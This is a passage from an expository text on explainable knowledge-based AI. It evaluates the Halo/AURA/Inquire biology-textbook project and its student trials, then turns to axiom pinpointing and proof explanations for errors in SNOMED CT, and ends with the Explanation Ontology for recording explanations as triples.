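"Why" questions were harder because much of the encoded biology, like MYCIN's rules, lacked its rationale. AURA could treat "Why is it important that membranes are selectively permeable?" as a request for a path from permeability to the membrane's function through a relation called "facilitates", but this worked only if a biologist had already entered the relation. AURA's general vocabulary could describe how one event in a process causes another, but it could not adequately represent many of the textbook's "because" statements, such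 as that the shape of phospholipid molecules makes them form double layers in water.

The team tested AURA on 1,836 questions made from its templates and covering the first eleven chapters. Domain experts judged 1,540 of the answers (84%) correct. This is a good score for a system of that period, but the questions were written in forms that AURA supported.

### The experiment with students

Inquire's developers then ran a controlled experiment with community-college students on the chapter about membranes. The Cite's *Botlike Book Can Fetch Answers* (2013) puts the number of students at 72, with a third using Inquire, a third the printed book and a third an ordinary digital version. They read for 60 minutes, did homework for 90 and then took a 20-minute quiz. The average scores were:

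| Group | Homework | Quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Inquire | 81 | 88 |
| Printed textbook | 71 | 81 |
| E-book without the AI features | 74 | 75 |

Nobody in the Inquire group received a D or an F, according to Chaudhri and colleagues, while some students in the control group did.

David Gunning, who managed the project at Vulcan, told Communications of the ACM that the homework result was "meaningfully significant; that's a letter grade difference". A letter grade describes the size of a gap, but statistical significance also depends on how widely the scores vary. With 24 students in each group, the 7-point gap between Inquire and print on the quiz would be significant at the usual 5% level only if scores within a group had a standard deviation below about 12 points. The 13-point gap between Inquire and the e-book is more convincing because it would be significant with a standard deviation of up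 to about 22 points.

The difference between the two groups without AI is another reason for caution. The print group scored 6 points higher than the e-book group on the quiz but 3 points lower on the homework. If two groups without the AI can differ by 6 points, Inquire's 7-point advantage over print is not very impressive. The experiment also covered just one chapter, lasted less than three hours and measured nothing after the quiz. The results are encouraging evidence of a short-term benefit, but they come from a small trial run by the people who built the product.

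The study is weaker evidence about the explanations. Inquire combined computed answers with suggested questions, pop-up definitions and summary pages, any of which might have raised the scores. What the comparison with the e-book can isolate depends on which features the e-book lacked, and the accounts differ. The Cite describes a regular digital textbook with basic highlighting and notes, whereas Communications of the ACM describes Inquire with only question answering switched off, and reports three groups of 25. If the second description is right, the gap between the two digital groups reflects question answering as a whole, but it does not show whether students benefited from seeing how concepts were connected or just from finding a correct statement quickly. Separating these effects would require another group that received the same answers without the connections.

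Students did at least seem to use the feature. The Cite attributes 520 questions to all 72 students, although only a third of the students had the question-answering version. If that third asked all the questions, each student asked about 22 on average, or one every seven minutes.

A later trial had less favourable results. *Asking Questions to Engage with Biology* (Koc Januchta et al., 2019) tested a successor based on a different textbook, *Life*, with a knowledge base of 5,000 concepts. Seventeen students at Stockholm University used it for one topic and a version without the question facility for another, spending 10 to 11 hours over two days on each. Students learned from both versions, with no clear advantage for the one that answered questions. On one topic, they may even have remembered facts slightly better with the plain version. They typed only 82 questions, about five each. Those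 who asked more also remembered more, but this might be because keen students do both. The sample was too small to rule out a benefit. But this trial came closer than the first to isolating the effect of question answering, and its results give no reason to credit the computed answers with the earlier gains.

### Would the method work for other textbooks?

Chaudhri and colleagues (2014) examined whether the same methods would work for four other textbooks. *Levine* is simpler than *Campbell*, *Raven* is at the same level, *Alberts* is an advanced text on cell biology, and *Kandel* is an advanced text on neuroscience. Biologists wrote questions that a student of each book might ask about membrane structure and the action potential (the electrical pulse by which nerve cells send signals). The biologists and knowledge engineers then judged together whether AURA's existing reasoning methods,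 or minor extensions of them, could handle each question. They also counted the statements in selected passages that AURA's vocabulary and guidelines could not adequately represent.

| Textbook | Questions judged within reach: action potential | Questions judged within reach: membranes | Statements not adequately represented: action potential | Statements not adequately represented: membranes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
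| *Levine* | 43 of 53 | 25 of 32 | 21% | 15% |
| *Raven* | 12 of 16 | 17 of 21 | 13% | 33% |
| *Alberts* | 16 of 19 | 47 of 48 | 26% | 31% |
| *Kandel* | 43 of 50 | 26 of 29 | 30% | 18% |
| All four | 114 of 138 | 115 of 130 | | |

That leaves 24 questions on action potentials and 15 on membranes that needed further research. The paper gives the total for action potentials as 22, but its rows add up to 24.

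The totals of 83% and 88% measure something different from the 84% that AURA scored on *Campbell*. For *Campbell*, experts marked answers that AURA had produced. Nobody had encoded the other four books, so there were no answers to mark. Instead, the team assumed that the necessary concepts were already in the knowledge base and judged whether a suitable reasoning method existed.

That assumption is a large one, because between 13% and 33% of the statements could not be encoded. Some were about what most cells do, or what a molecule can do but doesn't always. AURA also could not represent descriptions of how scientists tested a hypothesis, which are common in *Kandel*. An answer that depended on one of these statements could fail even with the right reasoning method. The question writers had also seen examples from the *Campbell* project, which the paper warns may have biased their choice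 of questions. The paper explicitly declines to conclude that AURA could answer 85% of all possible questions about these books.

AURA could not answer this question from *Raven*: if the sodium-potassium pump moves positive ions out of the cell, why don't negative ions also leave to balance the charge? A student who understands the pump might expect them to, so the answer has to explain what stops them. A path between two concepts may not include that explanation.

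### What the encoding cost

The knowledge base for *Campbell* contained more than 100,000 axioms. Chaudhri and colleagues estimate that it took at least twelve person-years, though they say the total is hard to assess. The project trained biologists with no background in knowledge representation to encode the knowledge in AURA. They could add classes, declare that two classes had no members in common, set numerical limits and draw concept graphs. A knowledge engineer handled anything that required new general vocabulary. Reviewers then checked each representation against the project's guidelines and tested it with questions.

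The team first evaluated AURA on about 50 pages each from physics, chemistry and biology textbooks. Biology gave the most promising results, so the team went on to about 315 pages, or 20 chapters, of the 56-chapter biology textbook (Chaudhri, Diniesh and colleagues, 2011, *Preliminary Steps Towards a Knowledge Factory Process*). Communications of the ACM describes a "knowledge factory" of four biologists in India that had encoded 40% of the text and planned to expand to 18 people and finish by the end of 2013. If the twelve person-years all went into 20 chapters, each chapter took one person about seven months, and at the same rate the other 36 would have taken more than another twenty person-years.

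Richard Baraniuk, an engineer at Rice University who was building a rival textbook system with machine learning, accepted the goal but doubted that the method would scale. He told *Communications of the ACM* that fifty more books would need an enormous investment of time and money. His own software could supposedly convert *Campbell* in a few hours of computing, but it produced a map of related concepts, which supports far fewer inferences than axioms do. The 2014 analysis only partly answers his objection. It found that experience with one book should speed up work on the next, but that each book needs its own customised knowledge base. It left open how many axioms could be reused and whether this would save money.

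SRI's part in Halo ended in 2013 with a substantial part of the book encoded. Chaudhri and colleagues do not give a reason. The same year, Allen founded a research institute whose flagship project, Aristo, was inspired by Halo, according to Wikipedia's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence*. Aristo relied on machine reading as well as reasoning, and about a year later it earned a D on a fourth-grade science test, as reported in Xconomy's *Paul Allen’s Artificial Intelligence Push, Research Grants*. The effort of encoding by hand probably influenced this change of direction, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Allen's researchers were willing to accept much worse results for a while to develop a method that did not need a biologist to encode every page.

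### Can language models do the encoding now?

A language model can now do the biologists' job of picking out the relevant sentences, rewriting them as general statements and drafting the concept graphs in minutes. This only partly answers Baraniuk, because it greatly reduces the work of producing a first draft but reduces the work of checking it much less.

For example, a model that closely follows the textbook's definition of a protoplast would make it a subclass of plant cell. A reviewer could easily approve this axiom because it is nearly a quotation from the book, yet it entails that protoplasts have cell walls. If the draft also states that a protoplast has no cell wall, the reasoner will find the contradiction by itself. Otherwise, nothing looks wrong until a student asks about protoplasts. A mistaken axiom about a large class is worse because every subclass inherits the mistake.

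This is also why it would be better to compare a model's draft with an expert's ontology by putting the same questions to both and having biologists mark the answers, as the Halo team did with its 1,836 questions. That test measures what follows from the axioms, which is what a student would read. Counting shared terms and subclass links would treat the protoplast error as one mismatch among thousands. However, marking the answers takes up experts' time, which the model was supposed to save.

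Faster drafting does not remove the limits of the language either. If AURA's vocabulary cannot express "most prokaryotes have cell walls", a model writing in it must omit or distort the statement. A model might propose new terms, but somebody must then decide what they mean and apply them consistently. Chaudhri has since called for a new profession of "knowledge curators" to prepare textbooks, starting with introductory courses such as biology and psychology. He evidently expects people to remain responsible for the content.

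Publishers can also skip the ontology and let a language model answer from the text. The *Campbell Biology* e-textbook now has a study tool that retrieves relevant passages and supplies them to a generative model, as Pearson's *Asking to Learn* describes. The Learning Scientists' *What 130,000 Student Questions to AI Reveal About Critical Thinking*, written by one of that report's authors, counts nearly 130,000 queries from more than 8,600 students, a scale Inquire never came close to. These figures do not show whether the answers were right.

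Frazier and Chaudhri, two members of the Inquire team, examined the quality of such answers in *Biologist’s Interview with Google Notebook* by questioning a Google tool about one textbook chapter on physiology. It did very well on calculations and on everyday problems, such as why a hiker's heart rate might rise in long sleeves, which AURA's templates were not built to handle. It did badly when asked why sponges have specialised internal tissues and why cold-blooded animals can't simply warm themselves with chemical reactions. Of 23 rated answers, 14 counted as helpful to a student and 9 as potentially harmful, 6 of them because of errors. The sample is small, the raters had spent years on the competing approach, and the slides are undated, so the model tested may be much weaker than current ones.

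Errors like these are also harder to fix than a wrong axiom in AURA, because when a language model misinterprets a correct passage, there is no mistake in the textbook to fix.

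## SNOMED CT: explaining a conclusion by the axioms that entail it

A wrong axiom in a large ontology is hard to find, though easy to correct once found. SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology that gives hospitals standard names for diseases, procedures and parts of the body. Its January 2005 release contained 379,704 axioms, which together entailed the false conclusion that every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand. Because nobody could read through all of them to find out why, researchers at the Technical University of Dresden wrote programs that pick out the few axioms from which a conclusion follows, a task known as axiom pinpointing.

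SNOMED CT's editors do not arrange its hierarchy entirely by hand. They write definitions, and a reasoner works out which classes are subclasses of which. Suntisrivaraporn, Baader and colleagues (2007), in *Replacing SEP-Triplets in SNOMED CT using Tractable Description Logic Operators*, give appendicitis as an example:

```
Appendicitis ≡ Inflammation ⊓ ∃hasLocation.Appendix
```

The sign ⊓ means "and", and ≡ means that the definition works in both directions, so every appendicitis is an inflammation located in an appendix, and every such inflammation is an appendicitis. If an editor defines a new disease as a bacterial inflammation of the appendix, the reasoner will classify it as a kind of appendicitis. The definitions use a variant of EL, the lightweight logic of the warfarin example. More than five million subclass relationships followed from the 2005 release, too many for anyone to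 check.

*Description Logic Over Terminology*, a guide from SNOMED International, which maintains SNOMED CT, presents this automated reasoning as a basis for analysing clinical data. A false subclass relationship can therefore produce a wrong count of patients. For example, a search for people who had lost a hand would also have returned people who had lost only a finger.

### The amputation error

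Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, reproduce the error in a small ontology of twelve axioms. Four of them are responsible, shown here with longer names:

```
1  AmputationOfFinger ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.FingerStructure
2  AmputationOfHand   ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.HandStructure
3  FingerStructure    ⊑ HandPart
4  HandPart           ⊑ HandStructure ⊓ ∃partOf.Hand
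```

SNOMED CT's editors used these odd-looking classes because EL cannot express that a part of a part is also a part of the whole. Each body part has three classes. For example, Hand contains whole hands, HandPart contains the proper parts of hands, and HandStructure contains both. The reasoner can then infer that fingers are parts of hands, and therefore of arms, using only subclass relationships.

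The false conclusion follows from four axioms. An amputation of a finger has its site in the structure of a finger (axiom 1). Anything in that structure is a part of a hand (axiom 3), and every part of a hand belongs to the structure of a hand (axiom 4). So the amputation has its site in the structure of a hand, which makes it an amputation of a hand (axiom 2).

Axiom 2 is wrong, though none of the four axioms looks wrong at a glance. It refers to HandStructure, which includes any part of a hand, when it should refer to Hand. Axiom 1 needs the corresponding change, because otherwise losing a fingertip would count as losing a finger.

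Logic alone does not single out axiom 2, because deleting any of the four axioms would remove the conclusion. But deleting axiom 3 would also remove the knowledge that fingers are parts of hands. The reasoner could then no longer draw the correct conclusion that an injury to a finger is an injury to a hand, which depends on axioms 3 and 4 in the same way. A program can therefore narrow the search to a few axioms, but someone who knows what an amputation is has to choose among them.

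In the real SNOMED CT, the set of axioms responsible for the conclusion had six members, because the editors had used two relations for location and a way of grouping them. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn's program showed that no other set was responsible.

Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues proposed a more thorough repair than editing two definitions. They found that many of the three-class groups were incomplete and that editors often used the structure class as if it were the body part itself, so similar errors were likely. They suggested moving to EL+, a slightly richer logic that still allows reasoning in polynomial time. In EL+, editors can write rules about chains of relations, with the sign ∘ joining one relation to the next:

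```
properPartOf ∘ properPartOf ⊑ properPartOf   (a part of a part is a part of the whole)
hasLocation  ∘ properPartOf ⊑ hasLocation    (what is located in a part is located in the whole)
hasExactLocation            ⊑ hasLocation    (an exact location is a location)
```

Definitions of injuries use hasLocation, so an injury to a finger is still an injury to a hand. Definitions of amputations use hasExactLocation, which does not carry over from part to whole, so an amputation of a finger is no longer classified as an amputation of a hand. When Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues rebuilt SNOMED CT's anatomy without the auxiliary classes, the number of classes fell from 54,380 to 18,125, and computing the hierarchy took 19 seconds instead of 15 minutes. They first had to find and complete all the groups, which took considerable effort.

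Manthey, Peñaloza and Rudolph credit the discovery of the six axioms with eventually changing how SNOMED CT's developers modelled anatomy (*Efficient Axiom Pinpointing in EL using SAT Technology*). Peñaloza reports in *Explaining Axiom Pinpointing* (2019) that the error has since gone. The discovery probably deserves slightly less credit, because Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues had already published both the diagnosis and the repair in 2007, and the 2008 paper presents its six axioms as agreeing with that diagnosis. The experts therefore already knew roughly where to look, which they won't for most errors.

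SNOMED International's briefing paper *Description Logic Enhancements* proposes giving the reasoner a wider range of logical features, but the organisation also warns in its documentation that each new feature has drawbacks, which should be weighed against the need for it.

### Finding one justification

The four axioms above are a justification of the false conclusion, in the logicians' sense introduced with the warfarin example. Formally, a set J is a justification of a conclusion α in an ontology O if:

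- J ⊆ O, meaning that J contains only axioms from the ontology
- J ⊨ α, meaning that J entails the conclusion
- no proper subset of J entails α.

The last condition does not make J the smallest such set, because another justification of the same conclusion may have fewer axioms.

Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn, in *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL*, give a simple algorithm for finding a justification:

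1. Start with the whole ontology.
2. Take out one axiom and ask the reasoner whether the rest still entails the conclusion.
3. If it does, leave the axiom out for good. If it does not, put the axiom back.
4. Go on until every axiom has had its turn. The axioms that remain are a justification.

One pass is enough because, in these logics, removing axioms never creates a new entailment. If the conclusion doesn't follow without a particular axiom, it still won't follow when other axioms are removed as well.

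Suppose, for example, that an ontology contains two routes from warfarin to a raised risk of bleeding:

```
a  Warfarin ⊑ Anticoagulant
b  Anticoagulant ⊑ RaisesBleedingRisk
c  Warfarin ⊑ VitaminKAntagonist
d  VitaminKAntagonist ⊑ RaisesBleedingRisk
```

If the algorithm tries removing a first, the conclusion still follows without a, and then without both a and b. It has to keep c and d, so the result is {c, d}. If it works backwards from d, the result is {a, b}. Both explanations are correct, and which one the user sees depends on the order in which the program tries the axioms.

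On SNOMED CT this algorithm needs one call to the reasoner for each of the 379,704 axioms. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn stopped it after 24 hours without a result. A version that tries to discard half of the remaining axioms at a time found the six axioms in 26 minutes, which is still too slow for an editor waiting for the result.

They solved the problem by collecting the relevant axioms first. Their program starts with the name AmputationOfFinger, adds each axiom whose left-hand side uses only names it has already reached, and then counts the names on the right-hand side as reached. They proved that the resulting set contains every justification for the superclasses of the starting class. For the amputation error, the set had 57 axioms. Collecting it took 0.04 seconds, and reducing it to the justification took another half second.

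They then tried the method on 27,477 subclass relationships, about 0.5% of the total. Justifications had 7 axioms on average and 36 at most, and 78% had ten or fewer. Finding one took about a second. An editor can read ten axioms, so these results make justifications practical for SNOMED CT, but they do not measure whether people understand what they read.

### Finding all of them

One justification may not be enough to repair an error. If raised bleeding risk were a false conclusion about warfarin, deleting a would not remove it, because c and d would still entail it. A program can find all the justifications with a search based on a method by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter. In the warfarin example it goes as follows:

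1. Find one justification, say {c, d}.
2. Delete c and look for a justification in what is left. This gives {a, b}.
3. Delete a as well. The conclusion no longer follows, so this branch of the search ends. Deleting b instead of a ends it too.
4. Go back, restore c and delete d. The search finds {a, b} again, and once more deleting either a or b ends the branch.
5. No branches remain, so {a, b} and {c, d} are the only justifications.

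Each branch ended with one of four pairs of axioms deleted: {a, c}, {b, c}, {a, d} or {b, d}. Each pair is a hitting set, meaning that it contains at least one axiom from every justification, so deleting it removes the conclusion. The search therefore also lists the possible ways to repair the ontology by deleting axioms.

Unfortunately, the number of justifications can grow exponentially. We can see this by linking n copies of the warfarin pattern in a chain, where A(0) is the starting class and A(n) is the last one:

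```
A(i-1) ⊑ P(i)      P(i) ⊑ A(i)
A(i-1) ⊑ Q(i)      Q(i) ⊑ A(i)      for i = 1, ..., n
```

A route from A(0) to A(n) can go through either P or Q at each link, independently of the other links, so the 4n axioms give 2ⁿ justifications of A(0) ⊑ A(n). With n = 10, there are 40 axioms and 1,024 justifications of 20 axioms each. Deleting any one axiom still leaves 512 justifications. (Baader and colleagues use a slightly more compact version with 3n axioms.) Finding only the shortest justification is also hard in general. Deciding whether a justification exists with at most a given number of axioms is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

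SNOMED CT is much less extreme than this. In Baader and Suntisrivaraporn's sample, 68% of the subclass relationships had just one justification. *Enumerating Justifications using Resolution* reports the first computation of all justifications for every subclass relationship that SNOMED CT entails.

The other 32% complicate the claim that a justification is a faithful explanation. When a conclusion has only one justification, any correct derivation must use every axiom in it. When there are several, the program may show {a, b}, which is sufficient for the conclusion, even though the reasoner used c and d. Deleting a and running the reasoner again also fails as a check, because the conclusion still follows from c and d.

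Some programs record which axioms the reasoner uses as it runs, which brings the explanation closer to the reasoner's own process. Peñaloza explains that this adds almost no overhead if the program keeps only the first derivation of each statement, but the recorded set may include superfluous axioms. The program then has to delete those axioms, and the result is again a set sufficient to entail the conclusion rather than a record of the run.

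### From justifications to proofs

An axiom in a justification may contain more than the conclusion needs. Axiom 4 includes two conditions, that every part of a hand belongs to the hand's structure and that every such part is part of a hand, but the amputation error depends only on the first. A laconic justification keeps only the parts of each axiom that the conclusion depends on. Here it would replace axiom 4 with HandPart ⊑ HandStructure, which makes it easier to see what an editor would have to change.

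What a justification lacks is the intermediate steps, which a proof supplies. For the amputation error they are:

1. FingerStructure ⊑ HandStructure, from axioms 3 and 4.
2. AmputationOfFinger ⊑ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.HandStructure, from axiom 1 and step 1.
3. AmputationOfFinger ⊑ AmputationOfHand, from axiom 2 and step 2.

These steps help locate the mistake. Step 2 is still true, because a finger amputation takes place somewhere in the structure of a hand. Step 3 is false, and the only new axiom it uses is axiom 2. An editor who reads only the list of four axioms has to work this out.

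*On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) defines a proof as a tree with axioms of the ontology as its leaves and the conclusion as its root, where the statements above each step entail the one below. A bare justification counts as a proof with a single step. The paper introduces Evee, a set of programs that generate proofs in several ways. For ontologies in EL+, Evee can select the smallest proof from the inferences made by the reasoner Elk.

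Richer logics need another approach, since few reasoners for them produce readable steps. Evee starts from a justification and eliminates names one at a time, keeping whatever follows about the remaining names. For example, eliminating HandPart from axioms 3 and 4 leaves a statement that connects FingerStructure directly to HandStructure. The steps are logically valid, but Evee constructs them after the reasoner has finished, so they show why the conclusion follows but not how the reasoner found it.

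Evee can also produce more detailed proofs by logging the inferences of a program that eliminates names. Alrabbaa and colleagues compared the two methods on 327 entailments from BioPortal, a public collection of biomedical ontologies. Within five minutes, the coarser method succeeded on 325 and the detailed one on 303. The detailed proofs were 90% larger on average, but their average step was only 10% simpler.

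Matthew Horridge and colleagues at the University of Manchester proposed the measure of simplicity, a score for how hard a justification is to understand, and tested it in experiments with OWL users. Such a score is useful because the number of axioms is a poor guide to difficulty. People easily follow a long chain of subclasses, but they may misread a single statement such as "every A has only rs that are Bs", which does not entail that any A has an r.

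Long proofs also need a good display. *Evonne* (2022) describes a web application that shows a proof next to the relevant part of the ontology. Users can hide or reveal steps and list terms they already know, so that the application omits explanations of axioms that use only those terms. One view starts with only the justification and the conclusion, and users reveal the steps between them as needed.

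### Do proofs help people?

The Dresden group and psychologists at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence ran four studies of proof formats. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) describes the first, in which 16 students with basic training in logic each worked through four proofs, including one of the amputation error. Each student saw a short text, a long text, a short tree and a long tree, and explained the reasoning aloud on video. The students rated the short proofs as easier in both formats. Their experience with logic did not measurably affect which format they found easier.

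Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, in *In the Head of the Beholder*, report all four studies:

| Participants | What the study compared | Average score on logical tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 students | Short and long proofs, as text or tree | No tasks | Students rated short proofs as easier |
| 101 people online | A general reasoning test and tasks about proofs | 16.0 out of 24 | The test explained 30% of the variation in scores |
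| 173 people online | Text and tree, static or interactive | 2.4 out of 12 | People ranked trees above texts but did no better with them |
| 108 people online | Text and tree | 2.3 out of 6 | Neither format had a detectable advantage |

The interactive proofs in the study with 173 people came from a prototype of Evonne, so the study is also some evidence about that tool. Participants ranked its interactive trees above both kinds of text, but the effect was tiny and scores were no better with the trees. Over 60% of participants had never worked with propositional logic, and the average score of 2.4 out of 12 suggests that the tasks were too hard for most of them. When nearly everyone fails, a real difference between formats is easy to miss. Some participants also rushed, because the pay was the same however long they took.

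Self-ratings can also be misleading, because an explanation may seem clear to someone who could not use it. In the first study, the researchers excluded one student who had rated the proofs as easy without understanding them.

Medical examples caused a different problem, because some students spotted a suspicious axiom from what they already knew, without needing the proof. The later studies therefore used invented words, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes", or single letters. This isolates the logic, but SNOMED CT editors would use medical knowledge at every step, so it is unclear how far the results apply to them.

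The 2022 study of Evee involved users closer to its intended audience, ten people who often worked with description logics. They generated pairs of proofs and said which was easier to understand. In the first task, six preferred the coarser proof, one preferred the detailed proof, and three saw no difference. In another task, seven found Elk's many simple steps easier than fewer, more complex ones. But they disagreed about whether a long proof with simple steps is easier as a whole, since a short proof gives a better overview. All ten preferred the optimised version of Elk's proof to the original. The study was small and did not test understanding, so it is mainly evidence that a tool should offer a choice of proofs.

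These studies tested how to display a proof, but the group had not yet tested whether people need one. None of the studies compared proofs with bare justifications. Alrabbaa and colleagues leave that comparison for future work and expect it to show a larger effect than the choice between text and tree. It seems very likely that intermediate steps help when the inference is difficult.

### Why not?

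Once the amputation error is repaired, someone editing the ontology might ask why an amputation of a finger is not an amputation of a hand. The ontology does not entail that it is, so there is no justification to show. *Why Not?* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of Evee that offers two other kinds of answer inside Protégé, a popular ontology editor.

A counterexample is a possible situation in which every axiom is true but the missing conclusion is false, which proves that the axioms do not entail the conclusion. For the amputation, it could be a patient who loses a finger but keeps the hand.

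The paper's example uses an incomplete pizza ontology, which fails to entail that a "spicy American" pizza is a spicy pizza. Evee's counterexample contained a topping that was both tomato and mozzarella. This was possible because the ontology had no axiom preventing a topping from being both a vegetable and a cheese. The user could add that axiom from the same screen and ask for a new example. The counterexample revealed a second gap in the ontology, but it did not directly show how to make the ontology entail that the pizza is spicy.

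Abduction gives a more practical answer by looking for a hypothesis, a set of axioms H such that O and H together entail the missing conclusion. *Connection-minimal Abduction in EL via Translation to FOL* (2022) calls this hypothesis the "missing piece". The definition alone is too broad, because the missing conclusion entails itself and so counts as a hypothesis. Evee therefore lets users restrict the vocabulary of the hypotheses, or looks for hypotheses more directly connected to the conclusion.

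Even a hypothesis that meets such conditions may be absurd. In the repaired ontology, adding Finger ⊑ Hand would again make every amputation of a finger an amputation of a hand. The axiom supplies what is logically missing, but an editor who accepted it would restore the old error in a worse form.

Many "why not?" questions are about individuals, such as why the drug d2 is missing from the list of Ana's risky drugs. Evee's counterexamples cover only relationships between classes, although one of its abduction methods can also handle facts about individuals. Recent work extends abduction to facts that contradict each other, as medical records sometimes do. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so no conclusion is ever missing. Repair semantics avoids this by reasoning from the largest subsets of the facts that are free of contradictions. *Why not?* (2025) develops abduction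 for facts in this setting, and *The More the Merrier* (2026) studies how to combine several desirable properties of a hypothesis in a version of EL that can express contradictions.

People also often ask why one thing is on a list when another is not. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) formalises such contrasts in description logic. In the warfarin example, a contrastive answer would be that the knowledge base classes w1 as an anticoagulant but contains no such statement about d2. This is more helpful than a full derivation for w1 or a long list of hypotheses about d2, because it states the difference the user asked about.

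### What a justification guarantees

If the reasoner works correctly, anyone who accepts every axiom in a justification must also accept the conclusion, and if the conclusion is false, at least one of those axioms must be false. A surgeon who doesn't know description logic can apply this reasoning to the six axioms, given a readable translation of them.

The guarantee does not cover whether the axioms are true. The justifications for the false conclusion about amputations and the true one about injuries have exactly the same form and share two of their four axioms, so examining the logic cannot reveal which conclusion is false. The axioms also do not explain why a definition uses HandStructure, so an editor cannot tell from them whether a colleague chose it deliberately or by mistake. Readers of MYCIN's rules similarly could not tell what each condition was for.

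A known error can also remain in use for months because, as Peñaloza notes, new versions of SNOMED CT come out twice a year. Until the error is corrected, every program that relies on the hierarchy, including a language model that queries it, can receive a false answer with a logically valid justification. Pinpointing also starts only when somebody finds a conclusion suspicious. People noticed the amputation error because it was absurd, but they may never ask for the justification of a false conclusion that sounds medically reasonable.

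## The Explanation Ontology and the web standards for recording explanations

An ontology editor can recompute a justification on request, but other explanations are lost unless a system stores them. Months after a program recommended a drug, a hospital may need to know which patient data and guideline the program used and what reason it gave the doctor. The Explanation Ontology is a vocabulary for recording this information in a knowledge graph. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues presented the first version in *Explanation Ontology* (2020), and a second paper with the same main title (2024) expanded it.

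Unlike SNOMED CT, which describes diseases and body parts, the Explanation Ontology describes explanations. It has slots for what the user asked, what the system recommended, how the system reached that recommendation and what knowledge it used. A designer or a program has to fill these slots, as the ontology doesn't give advice or write sentences.

### An explanation as triples

The main example comes from diabetes care. Chari and colleagues held a session with three diabetes specialists, built a prototype adviser from what they learned, and then had clinicians talk through a complex case with it. One question that came up was "Why Drug B over Drug A?" With shorter names and a few details left out, their record of the answer looks like this:

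```
:explanation1  a  eo:ContrastiveExplanation ;
    :addresses    :question1 ;
    ep:isBasedOn  :recA , :recB .

:question1  rdfs:label  "Why Drug B over Drug A?" .

:recA  a  eo:SystemRecommendation ;
    rdfs:label  "Drug A is not sufficient for the patient" ;
    prov:used   :finding .
:recB  a  eo:SystemRecommendation ;
    rdfs:label  "Drug B is recommended by the guidelines" ;
    prov:used   :guideline .

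:finding    a  eo:ContextualKnowledge , eo:Foil ;
    rdfs:label  "patient has hyperglycemia" .
:guideline  a  eo:ScientificKnowledge , eo:Fact ;
    rdfs:label  "Drug B is the preferred drug" .

:task1  a  eo:DeductiveTask ;
    sio:hasOutput  :recA , :recB ;
    prov:used      :finding , :guideline .
```

A semicolon means the next line has the same subject, and a comma means it has the same subject and relation. The letters before each colon show which vocabulary a term comes from. A "fact" here is a reason for choosing the selected option, and a "foil" is a reason for ruling out the other one. The AI task is the kind of reasoning used, here deduction. The ontology also has a slot for the AI method, the technique that carries out the task (such as an expert system), but the example leaves it empty. Other slots describe the user, the user's situation and the preferred form of presentation.

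This query asks what each recommendation rested on:

```
SELECT ?claim ?reason WHERE {
  :explanation1  ep:isBasedOn  ?rec .
  ?rec     rdfs:label  ?claim ;
           prov:used   ?source .
  ?source  rdfs:label  ?reason .
}
```

It returns two rows:

| claim | reason |
|---|---|
| Drug A is not sufficient for the patient | patient has hyperglycemia |
| Drug B is recommended by the guidelines | Drug B is the preferred drug |

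Neither row explains much. The second reason nearly repeats the claim, and the first leaves out why high blood sugar counts against Drug A. A doctor would probably guess that the patient already takes Drug A and that it hasn't worked, but no triple records this. The medical content is also all in the labels, which a reasoner treats as plain text. If we swapped "Drug A" and "Drug B" in every label, the reasoner would accept the record just as readily. Chari and colleagues left linking such content to medical ontologies for later.

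The ontology builds on an earlier, simpler design by Ilaria Tiddi and colleagues, which was meant to fit explanations in any discipline. It has four parts: the event to be explained, the earlier event that explains it, the theory that connects the two, and the context. Here these might be the recommendation of Drug B, the patient's blood sugar, the guideline and the planning of treatment. Chari and colleagues reused parts of this design but found it too narrow for AI systems. It has no place for the method that produced a recommendation, the person who reads it, or a similar past patient cited in an explanation.

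### Fifteen types of explanation

The first version of the ontology defined nine types of explanation, drawn from computer science, philosophy and the social sciences. The second version added the last six in this table, which come from a paper by Zhou and colleagues.

| Type | Typical question | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based | Where else has this advice applied? | A similar earlier case that had an explanation |
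| Contextual | What wider circumstances prompted it? | Knowledge about the situation beyond the basic inputs |
| Contrastive | Why this option and not that one? | Facts for one recommendation and a foil for another |
| Counterfactual | What if this input were different? | Other inputs and the recommendation they lead to |
| Everyday | Why does this make sense? | An account that fits the user's general knowledge |
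| Scientific | Which studies support it? | Evidence from a study or a scientific method |
| Simulation-based | What would happen if I followed it? | A working imitation of the situation |
| Statistical | How many people like this recovered? | Numerical evidence about the outcome |
| Trace-based | What steps did the system take? | A record of those steps |
| Data | What data did the system use? | A dataset among the inputs, or the training or test records |
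| Rationale | Why did the model decide this? | A trace, or an explanation of the single decision |
| Safety and performance | What makes the system reliable? | The system's design plans, or the training or test records |
| Impact | How will this affect me? | A statement of consequences |
| Fairness | Is the result biased? | A statement of consequences and a dataset |
| Responsibility | Who can review the decision? | A known developer |

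("Rationale" in this table is closer to a trace than to the domain reasons that MYCIN's rules lacked.)

The ontology also expresses these conditions as OWL definitions, so a reasoner can assign an explanation to a type in the same way that it classifies diseases in SNOMED CT. Leaving out some alternative relations, Chari and colleagues define a contextual explanation as follows, where ⊔ means "or":

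```
ContextualExplanation ≡
    ∃isBasedOn.(SystemRecommendation ⊔ ObjectRecord)
  ⊓ ∃isBasedOn.(ContextualKnowledge ⊓ ∃inRelationTo.(Situation ⊔ ObjectRecord))
```

An object record describes whatever the advice is about, such as a patient. The definition of a scientific explanation, from the first version, is easier to read with an abbreviation, E, for scientific evidence:

```
E ≡ ScientificKnowledge
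    ⊓ (∃wasGeneratedBy.Study ⊔ ∃wasAssociatedWith.ScientificMethod)

ScientificExplanation ≡
    (∃isBasedOn.SystemRecommendation ⊓ ∃isBasedOn.E)
  ⊔ ∃isBasedOn.(SystemRecommendation ⊓ ∃used.E)
```

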